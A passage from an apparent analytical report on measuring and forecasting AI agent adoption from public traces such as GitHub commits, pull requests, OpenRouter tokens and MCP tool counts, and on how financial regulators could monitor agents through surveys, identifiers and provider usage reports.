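|---|---|---|---|
| 986 million "commits" (pushes) | September 2024 to August 2025 | 82 million | GitHub |
| Nearly 5 billion "commits" (pushes sent and received) | 2025 | About 400 million | Xu and colleagues |
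| 12.9 billion commits | October 2024 to September 2025 | 1.1 billion | Rojas |
| 275 million commits a week | Early April 2026 | 1.2 billion | eddyg |
| 1.4 billion commits a month | Late April 2026 | 1.4 billion | *Ninety million pull requests* |
| 34.3 billion commits | October 2025 to September 2026 | 2.9 billion | Rojas |
| 7.4 billion commits a month | Autumn 2026 | 7.4 billion | Tom's Hardware |

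The chief operating officer compared 275 million commits a week, or about 14 billion a year, with 1 billion commits in 2025. That looks like a 14-fold increase, but the 1 billion is almost certainly the number of pushes (986 million), not commits. The increase is only 11% from the 12.9 billion commits in the year to September 2025.

The totals for 2026 are also inconsistent. Campbell reported in August that commits had doubled in four months, which would mean about 2.8 billion a month if April's figure was 1.4 billion. If no month up to April exceeded 1.4 billion, no month from May to August exceeded 2.8 billion, and September reached 7.4 billion, the total for the year to September would be at most 28.4 billion, well short of 34.3 billion. GitHub may have used a narrower definition in April than in its annual report.

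Pull request totals are more consistent than commit totals, so they are a safer basis for estimating how much GitHub has grown. The 2025 report gives 43.2 million merged pull requests a month, the April post gives 90 million, and the annual total of 1.3 billion for 2026 averages 108 million a month.

### How much of GitHub is public

The simple calculation put the public share of commits at about a tenth, but other comparisons give higher figures.

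| What the comparison uses | Period | Public share |
|---|---|---|
| Commits: Kinlan's count and a sixth of 7.4 billion a month | September 2025 | 10% |
| Contributions, including pushes, comments and reviews | Year to August 2025 | 18.5% |
| Commits: Kinlan's 57.8 million a week and the executive's 275 million | March and April 2026 | 21% |
| Pull requests: about 47 million a month and at most 275 million | Autumn 2026 | At least 17% |

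Only the second row comes from a single source with one definition. GitHub counted 1.12 billion public contributions and 4.97 billion private ones. It also reports that 63% of repositories were public, which contradicts the heise article's description of the same report. Public repositories are therefore the majority but receive far fewer contributions.

The 10% estimate may be too low because GitHub's internal total could include commits that its search leaves out, such as those on unmerged branches. The true share is probably closer to 20% than to 10%.

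Any estimate of total use depends on the share of commits assumed to be public. Claude Code's 3.8 million signed public commits a week would imply 38 million across GitHub if a tenth of commits were public, and 19 million if a fifth were. Both estimates assume that people in private projects use Claude Code and sign its commits at the same rate as people in public ones.

### Over 40% on GitHub, but nearer 20% in public samples

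In the spring, GitHub's figure for agents' share of pull requests was no higher than the public figure. By September, GitHub's had passed 40%, while Amplifying's public figures were 30.1% in October and 17.8% in November.

One explanation is that people use agents more in private projects. Amplifying's data imply about 47 million public pull requests a month. If GitHub's total for September was 275 million, about 17% of pull requests were public:

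**40% = 0.17 × public share + 0.83 × private share**

The private share must be about 45% if the public share is 17.8%, and about 42% if it is 30.1%. Both are close to GitHub's overall figure because public pull requests are such a small part of the total.

The other explanation is that GitHub detects more agents. It runs the platform, so it may recognise them from account or session records that outsiders can't see. If agents started 40% of pull requests in both public and private projects, Amplifying's sample would be missing more than half of agents' public pull requests, and its count by language would be missing a quarter.

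Better detection alone doesn't easily explain why the gap opened during 2026. Either GitHub must have become better at recognising agents after March, or agents became less likely to leave public marks. Copilot's agent and Jules have nearly disappeared from Amplifying's data, but their volumes were too small to explain the gap.

Faster growth in private use is therefore the more likely cause of most of the gap. Employers can pay for agents that volunteers might not buy. Amplifying notes that Microsoft sells Copilot, which has 4.7 million paying users, mainly for private company repositories. GitHub could test this explanation by publishing agents' share of pull requests separately for public and private repositories.

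### What people use agents for

The sources also disagree about how much agent use is for software and other computing work. Stein compares his results with data from three platforms.

| Source | Share for computing | Unit | Main users |
|---|---|---|---|
| MCP servers | 90% | Package downloads | Developers who install tools for agents |
| OpenRouter | 58% | Tokens | Developers who use several models |
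| Claude API | 52% | API use | Companies and developers who build on Claude |
| Perplexity Comet | 30% | Queries | People who use an AI web browser |

The share is highest where almost all the users are programmers and lowest for a consumer product. Someone who wants an agent to book a flight can open Comet but is unlikely to install an npm package. Most other work in Comet is productivity and learning, according to research Stein cites.

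Units matter here too, because coding uses more tokens per request than most other work. In OpenRouter's 2026 sample, the average coding request had about four times as many tokens as the average non-coding request. If the same ratio held in the earlier data behind the 58% figure, coding would have made up about 25% of requests, which would put OpenRouter below Comet.

The categories differ as well. The OpenRouter figure covers programming, while Stein's category also includes other IT work. OpenRouter's 2026 sample separates coding from agent tasks such as running a workflow, and coding made up only 33% of tokens. Some programming could now be in the workflow category, so the 33% figure doesn't necessarily mean that people were doing less programming with agents.

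Combining the four percentages into one figure for all agents would require knowing how much work each source represents, but package downloads, tokens and browser queries have no common unit. The comparison supports the narrower conclusion that computing work dominates in products for developers but not in the one consumer product in the table.

### What surveys add

Surveys can reach people and businesses that leave no public traces, such as a nurse who uses AI to draft letters or a shop that uses it to answer customers. They also include non-users, so they can estimate what share of a population uses AI.

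About a quarter of US businesses use AI, according to Census Bureau figures in Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (2026). The share is above 60% among computing and publishing firms. Gallup's *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (2026) reports that 16% of US employees used AI at work daily in the third quarter of the year. Another 37% used it less often, but at least a few times a year.

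These figures are compatible with the 72% for new software projects, because most businesses and employees don't produce software. They are also compatible with agents using 77% of OpenRouter's tokens, because a few people can use a very large number of tokens.

Both surveys ask about AI in general. Everyone who uses an agent also uses AI, so the answers should give an upper limit on agent use: no more than 16% of US employees used agents at work every day. Counts of signatures give a lower limit, but only for public software work, so the two methods rarely give upper and lower limits for the same quantity.

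Even the upper limit depends on respondents knowing that AI is being used. An employee might not realise that an agent handles their IT requests. A manager who responds on behalf of a whole company may not know that staff use their own AI accounts.

Surveys of firms and surveys of employees can give very different results without either being wrong. Suppose one company with 500 employees uses AI and nine companies with ten employees each don't. Then 10% of the companies use AI, but 85% of the employees work for one that does.

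The choice of respondents can have an even larger effect. In the 2025 survey cited by Stanford HAI, 88% of organisations said they used AI, more than three times the share the Census Bureau found a year later. Adoption can't have fallen that far in a year, so the two surveys must have covered different kinds of organisation or defined use differently.

People may also exaggerate their use of a fashionable technology. Khosravani and Mockus raise this concern about a 2023 GitHub survey of 500 US developers, in which 92% said they used AI coding tools. They add that such surveys can't measure how many commits the tools contributed to.

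Surveys about agents are harder to find. Stein cites a survey of 306 people who implement agents, which found that current deployments focus on tasks with few steps. It can't show how common agents are, because all the respondents already work with them. A survey of the general workforce would need careful wording, since people may use an agent inside a familiar product without knowing the term. Instead of using the word "agent", it could ask whether people had given software a task in the past week that it completed by taking several actions, such as editing files or sending messages. The answers would still show only how many people use agents, not how much they use them.

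## Forecasting from public traces

Traces of agent use have poorly predicted its level a year later. Extrapolating OpenRouter's agentic share from the summer of 2025 would have given about 9% for September 2026, but the actual share was 77%. SemiAnalysis's forecast was too high. In February 2026 it predicted that Claude Code would make more than 20% of commits by the end of the year, but by late November the share signed by Claude Code was probably about 3%.

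### What a trace can help forecast

The simplest forecast predicts the future value of the trace itself, such as agents' share of pull requests next spring. Forecasting any other outcome from the trace also requires estimating how the two are related.

The relationship between public traces and computing demand is fairly direct. GitHub's monthly commits rose sixfold in a year to 7.4 billion, and the company needed an extra 4 million processor cores and 160 petabytes of storage, according to Tom's Hardware's *GitHub says massive influx of AI-generated code*. That is about one extra core for every 1,500 extra commits a month. At the same ratio, GitHub would need nearly 5 million more cores if monthly commits doubled. It has good reason to make such forecasts, because record traffic caused "capacity failures" and an outage, according to Campbell. Token counts are a better guide to demand for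 the chips that run the models, as long as the forecaster allows for cached text.

Effects on work are harder to forecast. Borri and colleagues found that companies with more exposure to agentic tokens later posted fewer jobs, but found no decline in advertised wages. They also found no significant link between agentic exposure and investment after accounting for exposure to AI in general. A forecaster would have to assume that the relationship with job postings will last.

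More code may not mean more finished software. AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026), a news page on a site that tracks predictions about AI, summarises a study in which agents increased the volume of code but human review became a bottleneck. The site uses such findings as context for predictions, including one that AI would write 90% of code, but doesn't use them to grade those predictions.

Estimates of effort may be more useful for forecasting than counts of pull requests. Epoch AI, a research group, had three models estimate the engineering time in each of about 7,500 pull requests and took the median. The models received only a sample of each change, so their estimates could be wrong for large or unusual changes.

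### Why use is weak evidence of future capability

Tests can measure a model's abilities whether or not anyone uses it. Use also depends on price, habit and how easy a product is to install.

OpenRouter's agentic share stayed the same between June and September 2025, even as agents became more capable. O'Laughlin and colleagues cite data from METR, an organisation that tests AI models, showing that the length of task agents can complete doubled roughly every four months in 2024 and 2025. At that rate, it would have grown by about two thirds between June and September.

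A trace can also fall without any drop in use or capability. Weekly npm downloads of Claude Code dropped from about 13 million to 8 million in late April 2026. Amplifying attributes this to Anthropic changing its recommended installation method.

It makes more sense to forecast use from capability. O'Laughlin and colleagues do this when they argue that agents will spread through office work as they become able to handle longer tasks. They also cite a 2025 survey in which 84% of programmers used AI but only 31% used agents, and conclude that adoption is at an early stage. This conclusion assumes that most of the programmers who don't yet use agents eventually will.

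Use could still affect future capability if it brings in revenue that pays for better models. But public traces are a poor guide to revenue, because revenue per trace differs widely between agents. Amplifying estimates that Devin earns about $941 a year for each public commit or pull request attributed to it, and Claude Code about $13.

### Exponential and logistic growth

Under exponential growth, a quantity rises by the same percentage in every period:

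**use at time t = starting use × e^(k × t)**

The growth rate is k, and the doubling time is ln 2 ÷ k. Stein fits this curve to downloads of MCP servers, which rose 175-fold in the 13 months to February 2026. Using only the first and last months, k is ln 175 ÷ 13, or 0.40 a month, so downloads doubled about every 1.7 months.

A share can't grow exponentially for long, because it can't exceed 100%. Logistic growth follows an S-shaped curve that starts slowly, is steepest halfway to its ceiling and then levels off:

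**share at time t = ceiling ÷ (1 + e^(−k × (t − midpoint)))**

If the ceiling is 100%, the odds grow exponentially. The odds are the agents' share divided by everyone else's.

According to GitHub, agents started 17% of pull requests in March 2026 and more than 40% in September. If the September share was exactly 40%, exponential growth would multiply it by 40 ÷ 17 again, to 94% in March 2027. The odds that an agent started a pull request rose 3.25-fold over the same six months, from 17 ÷ 83 (0.205) to 40 ÷ 60 (0.667). If the odds rose 3.25-fold again, they would reach 2.17 in March 2027, a share of 68%.

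The next table adds a straight line and two logistic curves with lower ceilings.

| Curve | March 2027 | September 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Exponential | 94% | 221% (impossible) |
| Straight line | 63% | 86% |
| Logistic, ceiling of 100% | 68% | 88% |
| Logistic, ceiling of 60% | 55% | 59% |
| Logistic, ceiling of 50% | 48% | 50% |

All five curves pass exactly through both of GitHub's figures, so we can't use those figures to choose between the curves. Rounding also affects the forecasts. If the September share was really 45%, the logistic curve with a 100% ceiling would give a March forecast of 77%.

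The 68% forecast is based on agents' pull requests and all others continuing to grow at their recent rates. Agents would then start 660 million pull requests in March 2027, or more than 21 million a day. Limits on reviewers' time, computing capacity or customers' budgets could slow growth before then.

The growth in pull requests opened by agents showed no sign of slowing up to September 2026. Claw Times reported roughly 4 million in September 2025, and GitHub's figures imply about 18.3 million in March 2026. If the number had kept growing at the same exponential rate, it would have reached 84 million in September 2026, about a quarter below the actual 110 million.

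The same choice of curve affects a forecast by AI World. It said that agents would write more pull requests than humans within a year "at this pace", although it called this seemingly unrealistic. In its data on critical open-source projects, agents' share had risen from 2% to 10% in seven months. The share would reach 50% in another seven months if growth were exponential, nine months if it were logistic, and almost three years if it were linear.

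### What more data points can settle

Two points are too few to estimate a ceiling, and even 16 months of data may not be enough. Stein took the share of MCP downloads that were for general-purpose tools, which had reached 50%, and fitted a curve that levels off. His best estimate of the ceiling is 55%, with a 95% confidence interval from 50% to 100%. The share may therefore have already stopped growing, or it may eventually reach 100%.

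Stein estimates a ceiling of 21% for general-purpose servers' share of all published servers, with an interval of 21% to 21%. The interval is so narrow because the share had barely changed, but the share could still change in future. He chose between straight, quadratic and levelling-off curves by weighing simplicity against fit, and his intervals don't account for the possibility that he chose the wrong shape.

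A close fit to past data does not guarantee a good forecast. Stein's quadratic curve explains 97% of the variation in the share of new MCP servers that show signs of AI assistance. That share rose by an average of 4.1 percentage points a month and was 62% in February 2026. At that rate, it would pass 100% in a little over nine months.

### A historical test on OpenRouter

OpenRouter's agentic share barely changed from June to September 2025. Extending a straight line through these four months gives a forecast of about 9% for September 2026.

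A longer history would not have solved the problem. The table shows the forecasts that logistic growth with a ceiling of 100% would have given, based on the share in September 2025 and in one earlier month.

| Earlier month | Share in that month | Forecast for September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | 1.0% | 81% |
| March 2025 | 3.5% | 38% |
| April 2025 | 7.2% | 13% |
| May 2025 | 15.4% | 1% |
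| June 2025 | 8.5% | 8.5% |

The forecast based on February is close to the actual 76.8%. But a forecaster in September 2025 would have had little reason to prefer it, since the share had been flat for months.

The number of agentic tokens gave a better warning of later growth than their share of all tokens. Agentic tokens more than doubled between June and September 2025, from 0.82 to 1.82 trillion a month, but other tokens grew just as fast, so the agentic share barely changed. At the same growth rate, agentic tokens would have reached 44 trillion a month in September 2026. They actually reached 371 trillion, more than eight times as many.

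An error this large isn't surprising, given how erratic the data are. The weekly growth of agentic tokens has a standard deviation of about 36%. If each week's growth were independent of the last, a typical forecast error after a year would be a factor of about 13. The true uncertainty is probably smaller, because a surge in one week often reverses soon afterwards, as in May 2025.

Forecasts made after the rise began would have been closer. A logistic growth forecast based on the previous three months would have given 88% for September 2026 if made in December, 93% if made in March and 75% if made in June.

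### Did a product release cause the break?

The rise followed the release of Claude Code 2.0 in late September 2025 but was slow at first. The largest monthly increases were 9.7 percentage points in December and 15.3 points in February.

A better AI model could explain the delay. O'Laughlin and colleagues credit Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in late November, with making Claude Code's success possible. Both releases may have mattered, since Claude Code can do more with a better model. However, AI companies release products so often that almost any change in the data comes shortly after a release.

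The week-to-week data also don't suggest one common cause. The correlation between growth in agentic tokens on closed models and on open-weight models was only 0.04. If a single release had drawn people to agents of every kind, the two growth rates would probably have risen and fallen together more often.

Even with the right explanation, a forecaster in September 2025 would have needed to know which products were coming and how people would respond to them to make the forecast.

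### Scoring the 20% forecast

In February 2026, O'Laughlin and colleagues estimated Claude Code's share of public commits at 4% and forecast that "at the current trajectory" it would account for "20%+ of all daily commits by the end of 2026".

The forecast of 20% by the end of December implied slower growth than Anthropic reported. According to Amplifying, Anthropic cited the estimate and said the share had doubled in a month. At that pace, the share would have passed 20% in April and 100% in June. Reaching 20% only at the end of December required a doubling time of about 4.7 months.

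Scoring the forecast requires a weekly count of Claude Code's commits and a weekly total for public GitHub. Amplifying counted 3.2 million signed commits in the week ending 8 November and 3.8 million in the week of 23 November. Its *Agent Trends* conflicts with both counts, listing 11.5 million for late October in what seems to be the same measure.

The total number of weekly public commits is also uncertain. Kinlan counted 57.8 million in one week of March. The total would be about 116 million if public commits have doubled since then, or 166 million if they have grown sixfold since September 2025, as all commits on GitHub have.

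| Signed Claude Code commits a week | Share of 57.8 million | Share of 116 million | Share of 166 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.2 million | 5.5% | 2.8% | 1.9% |
| 3.8 million | 6.6% | 3.3% | 2.3% |
| 11.5 million | 19.9% | 9.9% | 6.9% |

The share comes close to 20% only when dividing the outlying count by a total from eight months earlier. With 116 million commits a week, Claude Code would need about 23 million to reach 20%, six times the latest count of signed commits. Search errors of 30 to 40% are too small to close that gap, and the deadline is less than four weeks away.

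Unsigned commits could raise Claude Code's true share, but five in every six of its commits would have to be unsigned for that share to reach 20%. That seems unlikely, because the tool signs commits by default. The 4% starting figure was almost certainly a count of signed commits too, so it is fair to judge the forecast by signed commits alone. On that basis, the forecast is very likely to fail.

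The forecast might look successful if judged by pull requests. By 8 November, Amplifying had found Claude's mark on 20.7% of 3,652 recent public pull requests. But the forecast was about commits, and even in the widely used packages covered by *A year of AI disclosure in critical packages*, only 5.32% of July commits declared any AI tool.

The forecast seems to have missed mainly because total commits grew, and predicting a share requires predicting the total too. Claude Code's signed commits have increased since February, when 4% was probably between 1.1 and 2.3 million a week, but other commits have also increased, so the share has not risen.

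### Do public tools appear before wider use?

Stein describes tools on developer platforms as early indicators of how people will use agents. His main example is an unofficial Google Calendar server that appeared in December 2024, four months before Anthropic's calendar tool and eight months before OpenAI's. He also cites a server for a Coinbase cryptocurrency wallet that appeared in January 2025, followed by an official version in April.

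It makes sense that hobbyist servers would appear before official products. A hobbyist can publish a server in a day, while a company has to test its product and decide who is responsible if an agent deletes a meeting or sends money to the wrong person. An official product did follow in both examples, but Stein doesn't report how often that happens. The calendar tool was also easy to predict without GitHub, since voice assistants had managed calendars for years.

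A fair test would start with all the tools that developers published. Suppose companies launched 50 official integrations in a year, and unofficial versions of 45 of them (90%) already existed. If developers had published tools for 5,000 products, fewer than 1% of those products would have had an official launch, and the list would have been little help in predicting which.

Stein's data could support part of this test, because he records when each server appeared and which ones came from registered companies. Those companies' servers, which are already official products, received 45 million of the 78 million downloads. For these, downloads could at best show that use will spread from developers to other people. Stein says only that this "might" happen and doesn't test it.

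Any lead may also shrink as agents change. Stein warns that his method will stop being useful if agents build their own tools as needed. General-purpose tools cause a similar problem because an agent that controls a web browser can open a calendar without a calendar server.

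## Policy monitoring with public traces

Public traces can help governments despite being poor forecasts, because officials often need only an early sign of where to investigate. In the only worked example from a government, the UK AI Security Institute counted public MCP servers with payment tools as part of a trial with the Bank of England. The count rose from 47 in January 2025 to 1,578 in February 2026. However, public agent tools of all kinds grew about as fast, and few financial firms expect to let agents make payments soon.

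### What an authority needs from a monitor

The Bank of England wants its monitoring of AI to be flexible and forward-looking, according to its *Financial Stability in Focus*. An authority that monitors agents should also use a measure that covers the sector it oversees and keeps the same definition over time. Companies and users shouldn't be able to change the result easily, and a rise should help the authority assess possible harm.

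| Trace | Sector covered | Speed | Stable definition | Hard to manipulate | Link to harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commit signatures | Public code | Days | No, defaults change | No, users can remove them | Weak |
| Pull requests | Public code | Days | Partly | No | Weak |
| Configuration files | Public code | Weeks | Partly | Partly | Weak, though some list permissions |
| Package downloads | Public and private code | Days | Partly | No, scripts can inflate them | Moderate if sorted by tool |
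| Token counts | Any field, but one platform | Days to months | Partly | Partly | Weak |
| Job advertisements | Most fields | Months early or late | No, vocabulary changes | Partly | Weak |
| Public agent tools | Any field, but public tools only | Often before wide use | Partly | No, anyone can publish one | Strongest |

Public tools have the strongest link to harm because their descriptions show what an agent could do. A regulator can learn more from one tool called "send_transaction" than from many signed commits. But the number of public tools is easy to inflate. Stein required only one star per GitHub project, so a developer with a friend's help could have doubled the January 2025 figure by publishing 47 slightly different payment servers.

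### How the payments monitor worked

Claude Sonnet 4.5 read each server's description and placed the server on a five-level scale of "payment autonomy".

| Level | What the server can do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing specific to payments | A server that controls a computer |
| 1 | Read payment information | A server that shows bank balances and past transactions |
| 2 | Create a payment request or link | A server that prepares an invoice for a customer to pay |
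| 3 | Pay through another company | A server that uses Stripe or PayPal |
| 4 | Pay directly | A server that sends cryptocurrency from a wallet |

It is unclear which levels the 1,578 servers include. The paper's text says they can execute payments, which suggests levels 3 and 4, but the chart caption says they have "any tools for payments", which could include servers that only display a balance.

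The scale measures how directly a server can move money, not how independently an agent acts. An agent with a level 4 wallet might need its owner's approval for every transfer, while one with a level 3 server might pay bills unattended.

The model also had to rely on what developers had written about their servers. It was instructed to classify a server as unrelated to payments when the documentation had too little detail to judge. A developer could therefore keep a payment server out of the count by not mentioning payments in its description.

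A second classification sorted every tool by its stakes, using workers' ratings of how much their decisions matter. The ratings come from O\*NET, the US government database of occupations. The model matched each tool to a task in O\*NET, and through that task to an occupation. On a scale from 0 to 100, Stein calls scores below 50 low-stakes, 50 to 75 medium-stakes and above 75 high-stakes. However, a note in the paper describes the absolute scores as meaningless and imprecise, which makes them a poor basis for fixed cut-offs.

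Each tool also takes its score from an occupation, so one that processes medical images gets a doctor's score even though it can't authorise a prescription. The ratings are more useful for finding unusual groups, such as high-stakes financial occupations, which had more action tools than the overall pattern predicted. However, stakes explained only about 3% of the variation between occupations.

### Did payment tools really take off?

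Six people checked the payment levels and agreed with the model 83% of the time, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.42. This is weaker support than it seems, because only 1,578 of the 19,388 servers in the dataset (8%) are payment servers. If the six people labelled a random sample of 100 servers, as in Stein's other checks, about eight would have been payment servers, and someone who answered "no payments" every time would have matched the model about 92% of the time. The 83% agreement would be more reassuring if the sample contained many more payment servers.

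If the model wrongly flagged even 5% of the servers unrelated to payments, those mistakes would make up more than 900 of the 1,578. They would also increase as developers published more servers, so they would look like a trend.

The number of payment servers grew 34-fold in 13 months, while the number of public agent tools grew 36-fold. The comparison is rough because one figure counts servers and the other counts tools, but it suggests that payment servers were no larger a share of the total in 2026 than in 2025. The increase in payment servers mostly reflects the spread of MCP.

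A change in the mix of payment servers would be more worrying than a change in their total. Stein reports a trend towards tools that let agents pay directly in cryptocurrency. These payments are harder to reverse and less regulated than bank transfers. If most new payment servers were at level 4, a regulator would have reason to investigate even if payment servers' overall share stayed the same.

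### From a count to an investigation

The authority could use the result to decide whom to question. If the monitor finds 200 new cryptocurrency servers in three months, for example, officials could look up which companies made the most popular ones and ask them how many transfers agents start, how large the transfers are and whether a person approves them. Stein recommends following up this way, through interviews and usage data.

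To monitor finance more fully, the paper proposes tracking agents' share of all transactions, their concentration in particular markets or periods, how closely their actions move together, and early signs that they are causing stress. Counting published tools can't provide any of these measures. For example, 10,000 agents that pay household bills on different days pose little danger to a bank, but the bank might run short of cash if the same agents all read the same news and moved their owners' savings within an hour.

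The second case is hard to spot by examining firms one at a time, because every agent may be working as intended. *The Mills Review*, published by the UK financial regulator, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), predicts that as people delegate more, risk will shift from harm within one firm towards harm across the system. Nobody has yet established how many agents, or how much correlation between them, would be dangerous. Stein leaves such thresholds to future work.

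### What the Bank has published since

The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee watches for threats to the whole financial system. On 1 April 2026, a few weeks after the tool study, it said that firms had not yet deployed agentic tools in ways that pose systemic risk, but that it expected the risks to increase, potentially rapidly (The Star, *Bank of England says it is testing AI risks to financial system*, 2026). The Bank's *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services* adds that the committee asked for more work on agents in payments and financial markets.

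In October, the Bank of England published *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), the fourth in a series of surveys with the FCA. DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026) reports that 196 firms responded and 105 completed the full version, which included questions about agents.

| Use of agents | Share of the 105 firms | Approximate number of firms |
|---|---|---|
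| Supporting human decisions | 80% | 84 |
| Acting within predefined rules | 46% | 48 |
| Acting with human approval for some steps | 22% | 23 |
| Acting with broad autonomy | 2% | 2 |
| Starting payments, making trades or approving customer outcomes, including plans for the next year | At most 9% for each | At most 9 |

The survey and the tool count are consistent because they cover different groups. A server can exist without any users, and the people who give an agent a cryptocurrency wallet may be hobbyists rather than banks. The survey leaves out hobbyists. It may also overstate use by financial firms as a whole, because firms with agents had more reason to answer detailed questions about them. The regulators present the results as evidence about participating firms.

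*Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (Business Quarter, 2026) reports that in November the committee still considered agents' role in systemically important functions limited. The article also describes Project Logos, in which the Bank and the Bank for International Settlements put AI agents in charge of portfolios in simulated markets. Such experiments could help establish when similar agents become dangerous together, which surveys and tool counts cannot do. The article cites the survey and the simulations but no counts of public tools, so it is unclear whether the trial influenced the committee's assessment.

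### When to use each kind of evidence

Stein compares public tools with three other sources that an authority could use.

| Criterion | Public tools | Web scraping | Interviews and surveys | Providers' usage data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early sign | Yes | Yes | No, months or a year late | Partly, once use begins |
| Wide coverage | Partly, mainly developers | Partly | Partly, selected firms | Yes, if companies agree |
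| Identifies user groups | No | Partly | Yes | Yes |
| Covers high-stakes use | Partly, public tools only | Partly, public announcements only | Yes, if answers are mandatory | Partly |
| Cheap and available | Yes | Partly | No | Partly |
| Best for | Early scanning | Early scanning | Detailed analysis | Both |

The advice is to scan public tools when nobody yet knows which uses matter, then turn to surveys, interviews and usage data once a use looks important. A scan of company websites would have found an announcement about Coinbase's cryptocurrency wallet around mid-2025, several months after the first server for it appeared on GitHub. Surveys of financial firms had not detected agent wallets by the time of the study.

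Surveys can be less late if they ask about plans, though. The October survey asked firms about the coming year, and DIGIT reports that 14% planned to introduce their first agents. The bigger problem is that surveys are infrequent. Earlier figures in the series are from 2022 and 2024, so a tool that becomes popular just after one survey might not appear in the results for two years. A monthly scan of public tools would fill that gap at little cost.

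### Private systems, browsers and tools that agents write

A bank that connects an agent to its own payment system has no reason to publish the connection, so the riskiest deployments may be missing from the data. Stein accepts this and calls the results a lower bound. He adds that the companies behind the official servers in the dataset earn about 20% of the UK AI sector's AI revenue. This shows that large suppliers publish tools, but it doesn't measure the share of private deployments that the monitor detects. Mandatory questions to regulated firms are a better way to find private deployments, at least within finance.

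General-purpose tools are harder to monitor. An agent with a web browser can log in to a bank, fill in a form and send money, but a server for general computer use counts as level 0 on the payment scale. By February 2026, about half of MCP downloads were for general-purpose tools, so a count of dedicated payment tools could fall even as agents made more payments.

Stein suggests tracking "skills" instead, which are published instructions for combining tools to do a particular job. A skill for paying suppliers would show what an agent is used for, which access to a browser doesn't. This would help only when people publish their instructions, and someone who tells an agent to "pay the electricity bill" doesn't need a skill.

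Agents that write their own tools could raise or lower the count. They make tools easier to publish, which would raise it, but an agent that writes a tool for one task and then deletes it leaves nothing to count. The best response is to monitor the point where the action takes effect. Whatever tool an agent uses, a bank transfer still goes through a bank. In a post on the Bank's staff blog, *Could financial infrastructure be used to govern AI agents?*, Denton (2025) argues for using payment systems as points where authorities can monitor and control agents. A bank would still have to recognise that an agent, not the customer, had sent the instruction.

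Labels can solve that problem only if people keep them. If project maintainers start to reject labelled work, users may turn the labels off, and the count will fall even if agent use doesn't. People are more likely to keep a label if they lose something by removing it. For example, a bank could refuse a payment from an agent without identification, but most code repositories accept an unlabelled commit.

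### A standard label for agent-written commits

A standard label would replace today's mix of co-author trailers, bot accounts and "Assisted-By" lines. It could name the agent and show whether the agent wrote the change or only helped. Researchers would then no longer lose track of an agent when its maker changed the wording of its signature.

Khosravani and Mockus argue that anyone auditing software for AI-related risks, such as subtle vulnerabilities, must first identify the code that AI wrote.

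The main privacy problem is that a public commit usually carries a person's name. A permanent record of when that person used an agent could interest employers, clients and anyone who thinks less of AI-assisted work. Companies might also object to revealing which agents they pay for. False labels do harm too, as the complaints about Microsoft's default Copilot credit showed.

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires providers of systems that generate text, images, audio or video to mark the output in a machine-readable way, with an exception for systems that assist with standard editing. The article doesn't mention commits, and a mark on generated text doesn't necessarily show that an agent was used. Whether a commit carries an agent label still depends on vendors' defaults and users' settings.

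### Identifiers for agents acting online

An identifier would accompany an agent's request to a bank, shop or website. Business Quarter reports that financial institutions will need to establish which system started a transaction, whom it represented and what authority it had. An identifier could include all three, for example that a particular shopping agent is acting for a particular customer and may spend up to £100.

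The idea has support from researchers and regulators. Stein cites agent IDs, which Chan, Kolt and colleagues proposed in 2024, as one way to distinguish agents from people online. Companies are already developing ways for agents to prove their identity, according to Bank Underground's *Agentic commerce and the battleground for new payments infrastructure* (2026). Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank of England, has questioned whether the current regulatory framework is adequate for agents in payments and trading, according to GRIP's *Bank of England calls for agentic AI regulation*.

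Identifiers would also make agents' share of payments measurable, though the measured share could be too low. If 20,000 of a bank's million monthly payments carried an agent identifier, and agents using their owners' passwords made another 30,000 without one, the measured share would be 2% but the true share would be 5%.

The risk to privacy depends on who can read the identifier. If every website sees the same one, companies could link a person's purchases, medical searches and travel bookings. In a safer design, the bank would know who the customer is, but the shop would learn only that the agent had permission to pay. Identifiers could also restrict competition, because a bank or shop that can recognise outside agents can block them. Some financial institutions already limit third-party automated access to customers' accounts.

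The UK's FCA plans a framework that covers agents' identity, delegated authority, accountability and execution, according to PYMNTS's *UK’s FCA Plans Regulatory Framework for Agentic Finance* (2026). In November, the FCA set out its expectations of firms, technology providers and social media platforms in *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026). Albu (2026), in *FCA sets out expectations for agentic AI in financial services*, reports that the regulator's main concern is agents that start transactions, move money, arrange borrowing or invest. Firms must work out which of these activities need authorisation, but this duty doesn't give each agent an identifier that another company's system can check.

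### Usage reports from providers

Model companies could disclose how much agents do without revealing individual conversations. A monthly report might give the number of tool calls by type of action, country and industry, and the share that a person approved. If every company used the same definitions, an authority could add up the results, which it can't do with the token totals that companies now publish voluntarily.

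Stein rates only usage data, out of the four sources, as suited to both scanning and detailed analysis. But access to it depends on agreements with the companies, and he expects that providers don't monitor some of the highest-stakes uses. In a 2024 paper with Bernardi and Dunlop, he also examined how governments could increase monitoring of AI after deployment.

Reports in broad categories pose less risk to privacy than identifiers, as long as each category covers enough customers. A category such as "payments by hospitals in Malta" might cover only one. Companies would also worry that rivals could learn which markets were growing, so an authority might have to keep each company's report confidential and publish only totals. Collecting the data would cost small providers more per customer, which is a reason to exempt providers below some size.

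The UK's Critical Third Parties regime offers a possible legal route to figures on agent use. It lets regulators oversee suppliers on which the financial system depends, once the Treasury has designated them. In April, Meg Hillier, chair of Parliament's Treasury Committee, complained that these powers were "sitting unused", according to The Star. At the time, the government expected to make its first designation decisions this year. Regulators would still have to ask designated suppliers for figures on agents specifically.

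Neither this regime nor a wider reporting duty would cover everyone. If someone runs an agent on their own computer using an open-weight model, there is no provider to report its tool calls. If the agent pays through a bank, the bank could still count the payment, but a transfer from a private cryptocurrency wallet might show only the wallet's address.
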